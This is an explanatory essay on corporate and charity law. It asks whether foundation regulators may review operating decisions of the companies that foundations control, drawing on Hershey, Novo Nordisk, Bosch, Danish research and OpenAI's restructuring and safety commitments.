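# Whether foundation regulators police the operating decisions of controlled companies

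## How foundations control companies, and who supervises the foundations

A foundation is an organization without owners, whose charter commits its board and assets to a purpose the founder chose. American founders have mostly used charitable trusts and nonprofit corporations, while Denmark and Germany have special statutes for foundations. The Center for Corporate Governance's *FAQ* compares the Danish form to an irrevocable trust, which the founder cannot take back. Some foundations hold enough votes in a business to choose its directors. This arrangement is common in northern Europe, especially in Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the hundred largest corporations, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). It is rare in the United States, but OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is one example.

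Suppose that a foundation for children's health controls a chocolate maker that sells bars containing lead. A food safety agency can order a recall and customers can sue, as they could with any chocolate maker. The public authority that supervises the foundation may have power only over the foundation's own money, or it may also be able to intervene in how the company makes its chocolate. This question has become a practical one with OpenAI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority to supervise charities to obtain safety commitments from the company. But when California sued over OpenAI's safety in November 2026, it did so under general consumer and nuisance law.

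### From the foundation's board to the product

The foundation's board votes the foundation's shares to elect the company's directors, who appoint a chief executive and oversee strategy. The chief executive's staff decide what the company sells, how they test it, where they make it and when they release it. These everyday choices are operating decisions. A foundation makes an ownership decision when it sells its stake or replaces the company's directors, as any large shareholder might. Founders and their lawyers have arranged this chain of control in quite different ways.

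A charitable trust is the controlling shareholder of The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. The trustee, Hershey Trust Company, casts 79.0% of the votes, according to The Hershey Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026). The trust dates from 1909 and has one beneficiary, the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania, which houses and teaches disadvantaged children.

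The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, through a holding company with 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*. Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model* describes the foundation's purpose as a duty to give the group's companies a stable basis and a duty to support scientific and humanitarian work.

According to Bosch, the German engineering group, 94% of its share capital is held by Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity in the form of a limited liability company. The charity is funded by the dividends, but it has transferred the voting rights on those shares to a separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, whose task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence.

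According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the equity when the present structure took effect in October 2025. The Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit corporation whose purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity.

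OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh. By default, that duty is mild. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, objected that directors under that plan would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The charter that OpenAI Group eventually adopted is stricter on safety. California law also uses "public benefit corporation" for a type of nonprofit that the state supervises as a charity, but OpenAI Group is not a charity.

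In all four cases, the foundation's share of the votes does not match its share of the capital. Each Class B share in Hershey carries ten votes and each common share carries one. The trust's 54.6 million Class B shares therefore give it about 546 million of the roughly 694 million votes, though it owns only 28% of all the shares. The separation goes further at OpenAI, where the power to appoint directors belongs to a special class of stock, Class N, so the Foundation could sell its entire equity stake and still choose the board. Bracy (2026) warns investors about this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The stake and rights to further shares were together worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Hershey's trustee has less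 freedom to sell, because its ten-vote shares turn into common shares if its holding falls below set thresholds, including 15% of all shares.

Foundations also differ in how closely they are tied to the company's board. Three of Hershey's eleven directors come from the board of the trust company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation nominates two members of Novo Nordisk's board and wants most of the others to be independent, to keep what its *Ownership* calls "an arm's length relationship". At OpenAI's restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, and the plan was for a second to leave the company's board within a year. A regulator who calls the OpenAI Foundation's directors to account is therefore dealing largely with the people who direct the company. A regulator who did the same at Robert Bosch Stiftung would be dealing with people who have no vote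 on the business. This was deliberate, and Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* presents the transfer of votes as a clear separation of the entrepreneurial side from the philanthropic one.

A foundation's control is looser still below the board. Hershey's directors do not run the company's day-to-day operations, and all of them, including the three from the trust company, must use their own business judgment in the company's interest. A controlling foundation governs mostly by choosing people. If the company sold chocolate containing lead, the foundation could dismiss the board, but it would often learn about the lead only when the public did. Some foundations also have vetoes, such as the Hershey trustee's over share issues and other steps that would end its majority. The OpenAI Foundation must approve a sale of the company or a change in its mission, and a committee of its board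 can halt the release of a model, which is unusually direct control over an operating decision.

### Who watches a body that nobody owns

Shareholders who dislike what a company's directors do can vote against them, sell their shares or, sometimes, sue. A foundation has no one in that position. The founder of a Danish foundation picks the first board, which generally elects its own successors, although the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences names the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that, outside the board, only government officials can remove its members. Private parties generally lack standing to sue over mismanagement. PwC's *10 gode råd til bestyrelsesmedlemmer* (2025), a Danish guide for board members, says that owners who expect a return monitor a company, whereas a public authority checks that a commercial foundation is effectively managed and pays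 out money for its stated purpose.

In the United States that authority is the state attorney general, who relies on *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), a power to act for the public that the states inherited from the English Crown. Pennsylvania's attorney general supervises Hershey's trust. OpenAI's nonprofit is supervised by the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates and holds assets. Delaware describes its role in almost limitless terms. Its attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California describes its task more narrowly. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit on the restructuring,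 lists supervision of charitable trusts, compliance with trusts and articles of incorporation, and protection of charitable assets. The list does not include a company's products, though compliance with the articles might cover them where the articles mention safety.

In Denmark, the Danish Business Authority supervises foundations that own businesses, under a statute written for them. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark*, the Authority must ensure that a foundation is responsibly managed and follows the law and its own articles. Hansmann and Thomsen interpret this power narrowly. They write that the regulator checks whether foundations act legally but "cannot intervene in business decisions", and that it can replace board members only for gross violations, which do not include poor management or low profits. In Germany, each federal state (Land)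 has its own authority that supervises the foundations seated there.

The Danish evidence mostly suggests that companies under such light supervision are not badly run. Hansmann and Thomsen report that their returns on equity are close to those of family-owned and widely held companies, and that their earnings are steadier. However, they warn that foreign buyers tend to take the most profitable investor-owned companies off the Danish exchange, which makes foundation-owned companies look better by comparison. The findings weaken the efficiency case for letting a regulator manage foundation-owned businesses. They have little bearing on safety, since a company can earn a steady return on a dangerous product for years before anyone discovers the danger.

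### Whether a decision was lawful, and whether it was wise

Regulators can review a decision for legality or for expediency. In a legality review, the regulator checks whether the decision broke the law or the foundation's charter. In an expediency review, the regulator judges whether the decision was a good one and can replace it with its own. Much of the disagreement about foundations is over which kind of review the law allows.

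Suppose an aunt leaves money for her nephew's education and asks a neighbor to spend it. If the neighbor buys himself a boat, he has broken the terms of the gift, and a judge with the power of legality review can make him repay the money. If he pays for piano lessons when the boy is failing mathematics, he may have chosen badly, but the same judge cannot intervene because piano lessons are education. A judge with the power of expediency review could cancel the lessons and hire a mathematics tutor.

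Checking legality is harder to separate from judging operating decisions when the foundation's purpose covers how the company should behave. Danish law does not require a foundation to have a charitable purpose, and the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen quote as typical, puts the continuation and development of the Hempel companies first and charity second. A regulator checking that charter would find little in it about dangerous products. Delaware, by contrast, describes OpenAI's mission as including the safe development and distribution of artificial general intelligence. Someone could argue that an unsafe release breaks a charter with that purpose, and even a regulator confined to legality would then have to judge what counts as safe.

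A regulator with no general power to second-guess a foundation's board may also judge whether a change is expedient when the board needs its consent. The European Law Institute's *ELI European Enterprise Foundations Model Law*, a draft statute for foundations that own businesses, has one article headed "Legality Supervision" and a separate one on approving charter amendments, mergers and dissolution. A bill from Denmark's business minister, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), shows why the separation matters, as it would let the regulator permit most charter changes if they are necessary or expedient and in the foundation's interest.

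### Six degrees of intervention

Foundation regulators have intervened in very different matters, and their interventions can be ranked from least to most intrusive. The examples use an invented company, Tarn Chocolate, controlled by the Tarn Foundation, whose purpose is to improve children's health.

1. Accounts and self-dealing. Self-dealing means transactions by which insiders profit at the foundation's expense. A director of the Tarn Foundation sells it his own house at twice the market price; the regulator finds the sale in the accounts and makes him repay the difference. The Danish Business Authority investigated this sort of thing in a decision that Erhvervsstyrelsen (2017) published without the foundation's name, asking whether grants, loans and fees between 2014 and 2016 had violated the charter, the foundation's interests or the statute. Hansmann and Thomsen know of very few Danish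 cases in which board members enriched themselves through deals with the controlled company, perhaps because foundations must disclose conflicted transactions in audited reports.

2. Preservation of assets. The foundation's board wants to pledge its Tarn shares as security for a loan to a failing hotel. The regulator stops the pledge because the foundation could lose everything it has. How Tarn makes chocolate does not enter into it.

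3. Use of money for the purpose. The foundation spends its dividends on an opera house, and the regulator orders it to spend them on children's health. The regulator is now reading the purpose and deciding what falls within it, but only for money that has already left the company.

4. Ownership decisions. The foundation plans to sell control of Tarn to a foreign rival, and the regulator asks a court to forbid the sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general did this to Hershey's trustees in 2002, an episode that Sitkoff and Klick (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, treat as a costly mistake.

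5. Conditions on company conduct attached to an approval. Tarn wants to restructure, and the foundation needs the regulator's consent. The regulator gives it on condition that the company test every batch of cocoa for lead. California and Delaware obtained OpenAI's safety commitments in this manner. The regulator's bargaining power lasts as long as the foundation wants something from it; after that, everything depends on whether it can enforce the promise.

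6. Direct review of an operating decision. No sale or restructuring is pending. Tarn's managers decide to ship bars without testing them, and the regulator examines that decision, finds it wrong and orders the company to hold the bars back, or orders the foundation to make the company do so.

A case's place on the scale depends on which decision the regulator judged, regardless of who received the order. If the regulator forces the foundation to dismiss Tarn's directors over the untested bars, the order is formally about ownership, but the case belongs at step 6 because the regulator has judged the testing. The step does not depend on whether the regulator reviews legality or expediency. A regulator limited to legality could reach step 6 if the Tarn Foundation's charter forbade it to let the company sell untested chocolate, while a regulator with full power of expediency review might only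 ever examine the foundation's grants. A food agency that recalls the bars is not on the scale, because it would treat Tarn the same way if Tarn had ordinary shareholders.

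## The case that supervision ends with the foundation's own affairs

Several specialists in foundation law hold that a regulator should stay below step 5, because how a company makes and sells its products is a matter for its directors and for the agencies and courts that police every other company. Some object even to step 4 when a regulator blocks a sale to protect local jobs. The fullest American statement of the case is law professor Brody's *Whose Public?* (2004), and the newest European one is the model law that the European Law Institute approved in December 2025. Brody writes mostly about decisions that charities make themselves, but her reasoning applies more strongly to a company that a charity controls.

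### A company with its own directors

Suppose Tarn Chocolate ships untested bars and the Tarn Foundation's regulator wants to stop it. The company is a separate legal person, and its directors owe their duties to it. Brody quotes a practitioner, Douglas Mancino, who says that in nonprofit hospital groups, a parent that disagrees with a subsidiary's board must replace the directors before it can take full control of the subsidiary's assets. If the foundation has to work through the company's directors, its regulator can hardly bypass them.

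In *Lefkowitz v. Lebensfeld*, New York's attorney general sued companies directly to make them pay overdue dividends to charities that owned their preferred stock. He relied on a statute that makes him the representative of charities' beneficiaries. In 1980 the state's highest court held that the statute did not authorize "a large scale incursion into the everyday affairs of charitable corporations". The charities could sue for their own dividends, and the attorney general could proceed against the charities' directors if they had failed in their duty. The decision is good authority on whom a regulator may sue but weaker authority on controlled companies, because preferred stock seldom carries control and nobody had asked the court to judge how the companies did business.

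The regulator must therefore act on the foundation, and its power there is also narrow. An attorney general, Brody writes, "is not a 'super' member of the board". In *Estate of Horton* (1970), a California appeals court likewise found no authority for treating the attorney general as a "super administrator of charities", though he could challenge contracts that involved collusion, fraud or other abuse. When Brody wrote, the California attorney general's office told the public on its website that it did not review disputes between a charity's directors and members over policy, or most legal actions between charities and outsiders. A regulator with no right to run a charity's own programs has even less claim to run a separate company's business.

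The regulator could still argue that the foundation's directors breached their duty by letting the untested bars go out. Courts usually apply the business judgment rule to such complaints, which means they do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. The European Law Institute's model law applies this rule to foundations that own businesses, and accepts that their directors may have to take calculated risks. It also gives legislators the option of requiring the regulator's approval for extraordinary decisions, such as some sales of the company. Even then, the Institute says, the regulator would assess whether the board had enough information and whether anyone had a conflict of interest, "not the business decision itself".

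This deference is partly due to ignorance. Brody points out that attorneys general lack the expertise and staff to deal with hundreds of thousands of charities, and that judges know little about what a charity needs to operate. She also fears that charities that give in too readily to state demands will take fewer risks and find fewer volunteers for their boards. This concern applies especially to a foundation that owns a business, because much of its wealth is in one company and it cannot avoid risk by buying government bonds.

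Deference does not excuse carelessness. In *Estate of Janes* (1997), New York's highest court held that a trustee had acted imprudently by leaving 71% of an estate in Kodak shares for seven years, given what the beneficiaries needed, and made it pay for the lost capital. The court did not have to judge how Kodak ran its business. The model law goes somewhat further by requiring a foundation to monitor its companies and to be a responsible owner, with regard for customers among others. A foundation board that had never asked whether Tarn tested its cocoa would have trouble showing that it had informed itself. On this view, though, the regulator could fault the board only for failing to ask, and could not decide how much testing was enough.

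### Elections and other people's money

Most American attorneys general are elected, and Brody argues that this tempts them to treat a charity's wealth as belonging to their own voters. Her main example is Mike Fisher, the attorney general who went to court over the Hershey sale in 2002. He was running for governor at the time and said his candidacy played no role in the case. Later that month his campaign ran an advertisement crediting him with "saving 6,000 more critical jobs", although protecting jobs at the chocolate company is not part of the trust's purpose.

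An older case involved something closer to an operating decision. Sailors' Snug Harbor, a Staten Island retirement home for seamen, wanted to move to North Carolina. New York's attorney general objected that the new site was remote and lacked what New York City could offer. The judge allowed the move, noting that fewer than 15% of recent residents had lived in the city before entering the home. The attorney general had defended the charity's neighbors rather than the people it served.

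Investors have a similar worry. In *Enterprise Foundations*, Jones quotes a warning from a Financial Times article about OpenAI's planned share offering that supervision by attorneys general "can unfold in unpredictable ways".

A regulator who gets a business decision wrong also loses no money by it. The losses that Sitkoff and Klick attribute to the blocked Hershey sale fell on shareholders and the trust, not on the attorney general's office. But this argument is weaker than it seems, because foundation directors do not lose money by their mistakes either. In Denmark they receive a fixed fee, which averaged about $13,000 a year in the sample that Hansmann and Thomsen studied. The political argument is stronger, but it applies less to Danish and German supervisors, who are civil servants and do not run for office. It also applies less when a regulator stops the sale of contaminated chocolate.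 That protects customers everywhere, so local favoritism is less of a danger than in a fight over where a factory should be.

### What Danish companies show about distance

The economic case for restraint rests on research into how closely foundations involve themselves in their companies. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, use the term "managerial distance" for the extent to which a foundation's board stays out of the company's affairs and sees its results as an outside owner would. Their later version, which appeared in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021, uses a revised measure called the Foundation Governance Index. For that version they took 110 of the larger Danish companies in which a foundation held more than half of the votes, and followed them from 2003 to 2008. A company scores one point for each of these features:

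- no more than two people sit on both boards;
- private investors own a minority of the shares;
- a minority of the shares trades on the stock exchange;
- the foundation owns more than one company;
- the foundation and the company have different addresses;
- the foundation's charter names a general charitable purpose.

The maximum score is five, because minority shares cannot be both private and listed. Each extra point was associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher return on assets (profit before interest and tax as a share of total assets), a large difference given the average return of 5.0%. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for the rest. More distant foundations also replaced the company's chief executive more often, and there is weaker evidence that they did so especially when profits were poor.

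Returns were highest where up to a quarter of the foundation's board, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board, and below average where nobody did. Hansmann and Thomsen illustrate the problem of too much distance with a foundation board living in Tahiti, which they say would be unlikely to govern a Danish company well.

A defender of restraint would argue that if foundations do best when they choose good people and judge them by results, a regulator who pushes a foundation into day-to-day decisions may damage the company. This argument depends first on whether distance between foundation and company causes higher returns. Higher returns could instead create distance, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares, buy a second business or pay for separate offices. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen scored 84 of the companies on distance for 1998. Those scores predicted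 returns in 2003–2008, while high returns in 1998 did not lead to high scores later. Hansmann and Thomsen concede that 1998 may have been an unusual year. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but boards changed so little in five years that this test could have missed a real effect. The result therefore comes almost entirely from comparing different companies, which may differ in ways that nobody measured.

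Even if distance does cause higher returns, the study cannot show how an intrusive regulator would affect them, because all 110 companies were under the same light Danish supervision. The study therefore supports keeping regulators at a distance only by analogy with foundation boards. The analogy is reasonable, because a regulator knows even less about the business than the foundation does.

Evidence from other countries has the same gap. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared 97 listed foundation-owned companies worldwide with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well on return on assets and on market value relative to assets. Schröder and Thomsen do not conclude that foundation ownership is superior, because founders choose it for reasons that are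 hard to measure and companies rarely switch into or out of it. They also found that privately held foundation-owned companies were more profitable than listed ones, the reverse of the Danish sample, so at least one component of distance, stock-market listing, may not go with higher profitability outside Denmark.

IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* summarizes research by Schröder and a coauthor in 28 countries that bears more directly on how companies behave. Foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than others on environmental, social and governance measures. These scores combine many kinds of conduct, so a company can score well and still sell a dangerous product. Foundations that own companies, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for both the 2025 study and the European model law. These foundations have an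 interest in light supervision, although that does not make the study or the model law wrong.

How far any of this applies to a company like OpenAI depends on why the foundation wants control. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for their income from companies that it controls so that the business itself will follow the nonprofit's mission. Danish foundation-owned companies typically sell things like beer, container shipping and hearing aids, which Hansmann and Thomsen think customers can judge without unusual difficulty. A foundation that wants income from a brewery can safely let others run it. The evidence is much less informative about a foundation that took control because customers cannot judge the product. According to Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance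 and Role of Foundations*, Eldar and Ørberg have also written that OpenAI's revised structure increasingly resembles the European model of a profit-seeking company that funds charity. If they are right, the Danish findings apply to OpenAI better than its stated mission would suggest.

### Directors who sit on both boards

Courts defer to directors on the assumption that they have no conflicting loyalties, but many foundation directors do have them. In the Danish sample, the company's own directors made up 55% of the average foundation board, and 39% of the companies had completely overlapping boards. If Tarn were one of them, the directors who should ask why the company skipped its tests would be the same ones who agreed to skip them. Hansmann and Thomsen expect such boards to monitor themselves badly, because the company's managers can lobby the directors constantly, and the directors identify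 with the company and share its overconfidence. OpenAI's two boards consist mostly of the same people. This overlap is the most damaging objection to the view, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the research the view relies on.

Defenders of restraint reply that a conflict of interest is a reason to change who decides but does not entitle the regulator to decide instead. Brody notes that a court can appoint special trustees or directors when it doubts a board's independence. A court in Hawaii did this for the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust worth billions of dollars, during its tax dispute with the federal government. The model law requires some independence from the company and calls for disinterested members to approve dealings between foundation directors and the company. Denmark took a similar course with its foundation-owned banks. The law had required most members of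 each banking foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2011, after several banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis, partly because the foundations had monitored them poorly.

The reply is convincing for a single dispute, such as a tax claim or a sale. It is harder to apply to decisions that a company makes every few weeks, because the special directors would have to become permanent. The Danish returns also suggest that a board with no ties to the company may know too little. Outsiders can rarely sue, so the regulator has to bring the conflict before a court. The regulator could then ask whether the right people had approved the untested bars and leave the bars' safety to the food agency.

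### What would refute the view

A clear case at step 5 or 6 that rested on foundation law (the foundation statute, the charter or the regulator's power over charities) would show that the view is wrong about the record. A consumer protection suit would not count, even if the attorney general who brought it also supervised the foundation.

A lack of reported cases supports the view only moderately. As Brody observes, most charity enforcement never leads to a published decision, and a charity under pressure usually prefers to settle quietly. A regulator may have pressed a foundation about its company's products without any record of it appearing in the law reports.

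Settlements also make step 5 less decisive than step 6. A safety condition in a settlement would show that regulators reach into operations, but defenders of restraint could argue that the foundation accepted it to get its deal through, whether or not a court would have imposed it. They could not say that about a step 6 order that the foundation had fought and a court had upheld.

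## The case that supervisors may review company conduct that bears on the charitable purpose

People who hold the opposing view think a regulator may review a company's conduct when the purpose of the foundation that controls it is to influence that conduct. They can still agree with Brody that a regulator should not run a chocolate company for the sake of a school. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter sent that April to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, made the fullest case for this view. Its signatories included law professors, former OpenAI employees, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The letter opposed OpenAI's first restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, but much of its reasoning also applies to a foundation that keeps control and fails to use it.

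### From the purpose to the product

The argument has four steps:

1. The regulator enforces the foundation's purpose as well as guarding its money.
2. Control of a company is itself a charitable asset, separate from the dividends.
3. The foundation's directors must use that control for the purpose, just as they must use the money for it.
4. If the purpose concerns what the company does, directors who let the company defeat it have breached their duty, even if nobody stole anything and the shares have gone up.

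Suppose the Tarn Foundation's directors learn that Tarn is about to ship bars containing lead. They could replace the company's board, but they do nothing. On this view, they are like directors of a charity that owns a children's clinic and keeps it closed. The regulator would sue the foundation's directors and would not need to sue the company, so it would not matter that Tarn is a separate legal person with its own board.

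For the first and least controversial step, the letter cites *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's highest court held that those who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The court left it to the attorney general to protect the beneficiaries. California's attorney general takes a similar position on assets. In December 2024 his office reminded OpenAI that its assets "are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*.

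The signatories defend the second step by imagining a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spends the proceeds on other good causes. They argue that, however high the price, the nonprofit would have lost its best means of pursuing its purpose. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, two scholars who also opposed OpenAI's plan, wrote in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) that the nonprofit need not remain the parent company if it received fair value, including for the loss of control, had an independent board and went on to monitor AI companies. They too treat control as a valuable asset of the charity, but they think it can be sold at a fair price.

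The third step must overcome the business judgment rule, and *Oberly* again helps the advocates. The court said that an action posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the foundation's charitable goals would be outside its powers. Approval by disinterested directors would not protect a transaction that clearly threatened those goals. If a court applied this to a product, the directors' good faith would not be a complete defense. But the signatories were using *Oberly* against a transfer of control, which is the foundation's own decision. The company decides when to release a product, so to apply *Oberly* there, a court would have to treat the foundation's failure to stop the release as an action.

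### A school and a technology

Whether the fourth step works depends on the charitable purpose. The Hershey trust supports the Milton Hershey School, which Eldar and Ørberg describe as providing "free education and care for children in need". That purpose has nothing to do with chocolate, and any other company that paid the same dividends would serve the school equally well. If Hershey sold contaminated bars and its shares collapsed, Pennsylvania's attorney general could ask whether the trustees had looked after their investment, but could not argue that the school's purpose had failed because customers fell ill.

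OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives its nonprofit the purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including through AI research. According to an essay by Chan Loui, the certificate also says that the nonprofit may support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology" and that "[t]he resulting technology will benefit the public". Dividends cannot satisfy a purpose like this. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) did great harm, the purpose would have failed even if the Foundation spent its share of the profits on worthwhile hospitals.

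Ellen Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote an earlier, less demanding version of the clause in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a summary of their 2024 article on how a charity's board controls its subsidiaries. That version referred to the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, and to making it open source when applicable. A charity could do most of that by publishing software. The present clause specifies a result, which gives a regulator more reason to look at what happens after a release.

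Eldar and Ørberg count Hershey among the companies that a nonprofit controls for income. By contrast, they say OpenAI's nonprofit did not need to give away much money, because supervising the company was its charitable work. They also give the example of the Greyston Foundation, which owns Greyston Bakery to employ people whom other employers will not hire. If the bakery stopped hiring them, the foundation would have failed, even if the bakery's profits doubled. The foundation's regulator could detect that failure only by looking at whom the bakery hires, which is an operating decision.

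Taxes provide another argument for treating OpenAI like the bakery. American charities pay tax on income from businesses unrelated to their purpose. Eldar and Ørberg report that, under OpenAI's structure before October 2025, a broad reading of this rule allowed its nonprofit to treat income from ChatGPT as related. A charity that relied on that reading would find it hard to argue to an attorney general that ChatGPT's safety was unrelated to its purpose.

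The Tarn Foundation is a harder case than any of these. Its founder may have wanted the company only to pay for clinics, or may also have cared about what Tarn sold to children, and the words "to improve children's health" fit both. A court would have to decide which the founder meant before it could say whether lead in the chocolate breached the foundation's purpose or was only a problem for the food agency. Jones suggests that the first reading is normal in Europe. He writes that the destination of the income is what counts there, so a charitable parent may be as ruthless in business as anyone else.

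### How far the advocates go

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz rely mainly on the duties of the foundation's own board. Under OpenAI's earlier structure, investors signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern the business and that the business would operate in line with the charitable purposes. The scholars apply this argument to November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back after almost all the employees threatened to leave. They write that the directors were doing their duty if they acted because they could no longer tell whether Altman was advancing the charitable purpose.

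This supports the third step, but it defends a charity's board, not a regulator who overrules one. The same authors warn that the most careful structure is useless if directors neglect their duties, and that regulators with depleted budgets will struggle to intervene effectively. Chan Loui's later articles address whether OpenAI could abandon nonprofit control, an ownership decision, and do not propose that an attorney general review individual releases. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), she said that an attorney general could remove a charity's directors and, she thought, choose their replacements. When the hosts pressed her on what else a director had to fear, she mentioned possible penalties but agreed that the directors probably had insurance.

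Not for Private Gain (2025) has gone further, though in a follow-up letter in May 2025 it told the attorneys general that their authority reached only as far as that of the nonprofit's board. Until then the nonprofit had managed the operating company directly. As a controlling shareholder, it would mostly just elect directors. It could dismiss a board that put profit first, but the new directors would have the same duty to balance the mission against profit and might feel bound to make the same choice.

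The purpose argument therefore depends on both a well-worded purpose and the foundation's legal power to make the company follow it. OpenAI's settlement with the two states in October 2025 preserved some of that power for safety decisions. After the settlement, Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) claimed that the attorneys general could "in principle" intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if its Safety and Security Committee failed, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release. The second would be an intervention at step 6 of the scale, carried out through the Foundation. Jones agrees that the attorneys general could force the Foundation to put public benefit ahead of profit, but he too qualifies the claim, with the word "theoretically".

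EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, criticizes OpenAI's conduct but has made modest requests of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), one member pointed to a criminal investigation in Florida over a fatal shooting and accused OpenAI of undermining efforts to make chatbots safe for children. The coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance prevents conflicts of interest. An earlier letter from more than 50 California labor and nonprofit groups, quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, accused the nonprofit of both letting charitable assets go to private profit and subverting its mission to advance safe AI.

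The boldest official statement came from the attorneys general. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board that ensuring the safe deployment of its products "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex (2025). This is the fourth step almost word for word, applied to a product already on the market. However, they wrote the letter while OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, and a letter is not subject to appeal. California's lawsuit of November 2026 relied on consumer and nuisance law instead, although the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company.

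The best-known private lawsuit over OpenAI's mission also left the matter unsettled. Elon Musk, an early donor, claimed that OpenAI had taken his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late (The Sacramento Bee, 2026).

### Whether the purpose is too vague to forbid anything

A purpose can concern the product and still be too vague to enforce. "Benefits all of humanity" sets no threshold for risk. Almost any release helps some people and harms others, and the certificate gives no method for weighing the benefits against the harms. The word "safely" appears only in the sentence about what the nonprofit may do, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that safety work is permitted but not required. They could also point out that the purpose is about AGI, and that a chatbot far short of AGI could still give a teenager lethal advice.

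The advocates have a fairly good answer to the arguments about wording. "Ensure" is a strong verb. The promise that the resulting technology will benefit the public follows a reference to AI research in general, so it may well cover systems that fall short of AGI. Bonta and Jennings evidently read the mission that way when they invoked it over ChatGPT.

The missing threshold is a more serious problem. Vague purposes still rule some things out. The aunt who left money for her nephew's education did not define education, but the neighbor could not spend the money on a boat. Similarly, a foundation that knowingly let its company release a model likely to help people make biological weapons could hardly claim to be ensuring that AI benefits humanity. Eldar and Ørberg admit that it is hard to verify whether a business serves a social purpose and that enforcement will be imperfect, but they expect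 supervision to help where a company has largely abandoned its mission. Most real disputes remain out of reach, because the usual question is whether a model needs another month of testing, and the clause gives a court no standard for deciding that.

A regulator could check a more specific promise more easily than a benefit to humanity. For example, OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, commits it to give up the race and help a rival that is about to build AGI first, if the rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", although people would argue about which rivals qualify. The settlement required the company to adopt the Charter, but Not for Private Gain concedes that this commitment is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

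### Whether racing ahead can serve the purpose

OpenAI's directors could also defend a hurried release as a way of serving the mission. If someone will build AGI anyway, humanity may be better off if a careful developer gets there first, and a developer that falls behind loses its influence over how the technology turns out. Altman made a similar argument before OpenAI existed, writing in a 2015 email that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The Charter likewise states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. Bethany McLean, a host of *Profit or Purpose?*, went further, suggesting that if OpenAI shut down, its rivals would carry on and the loss would be "a blip".

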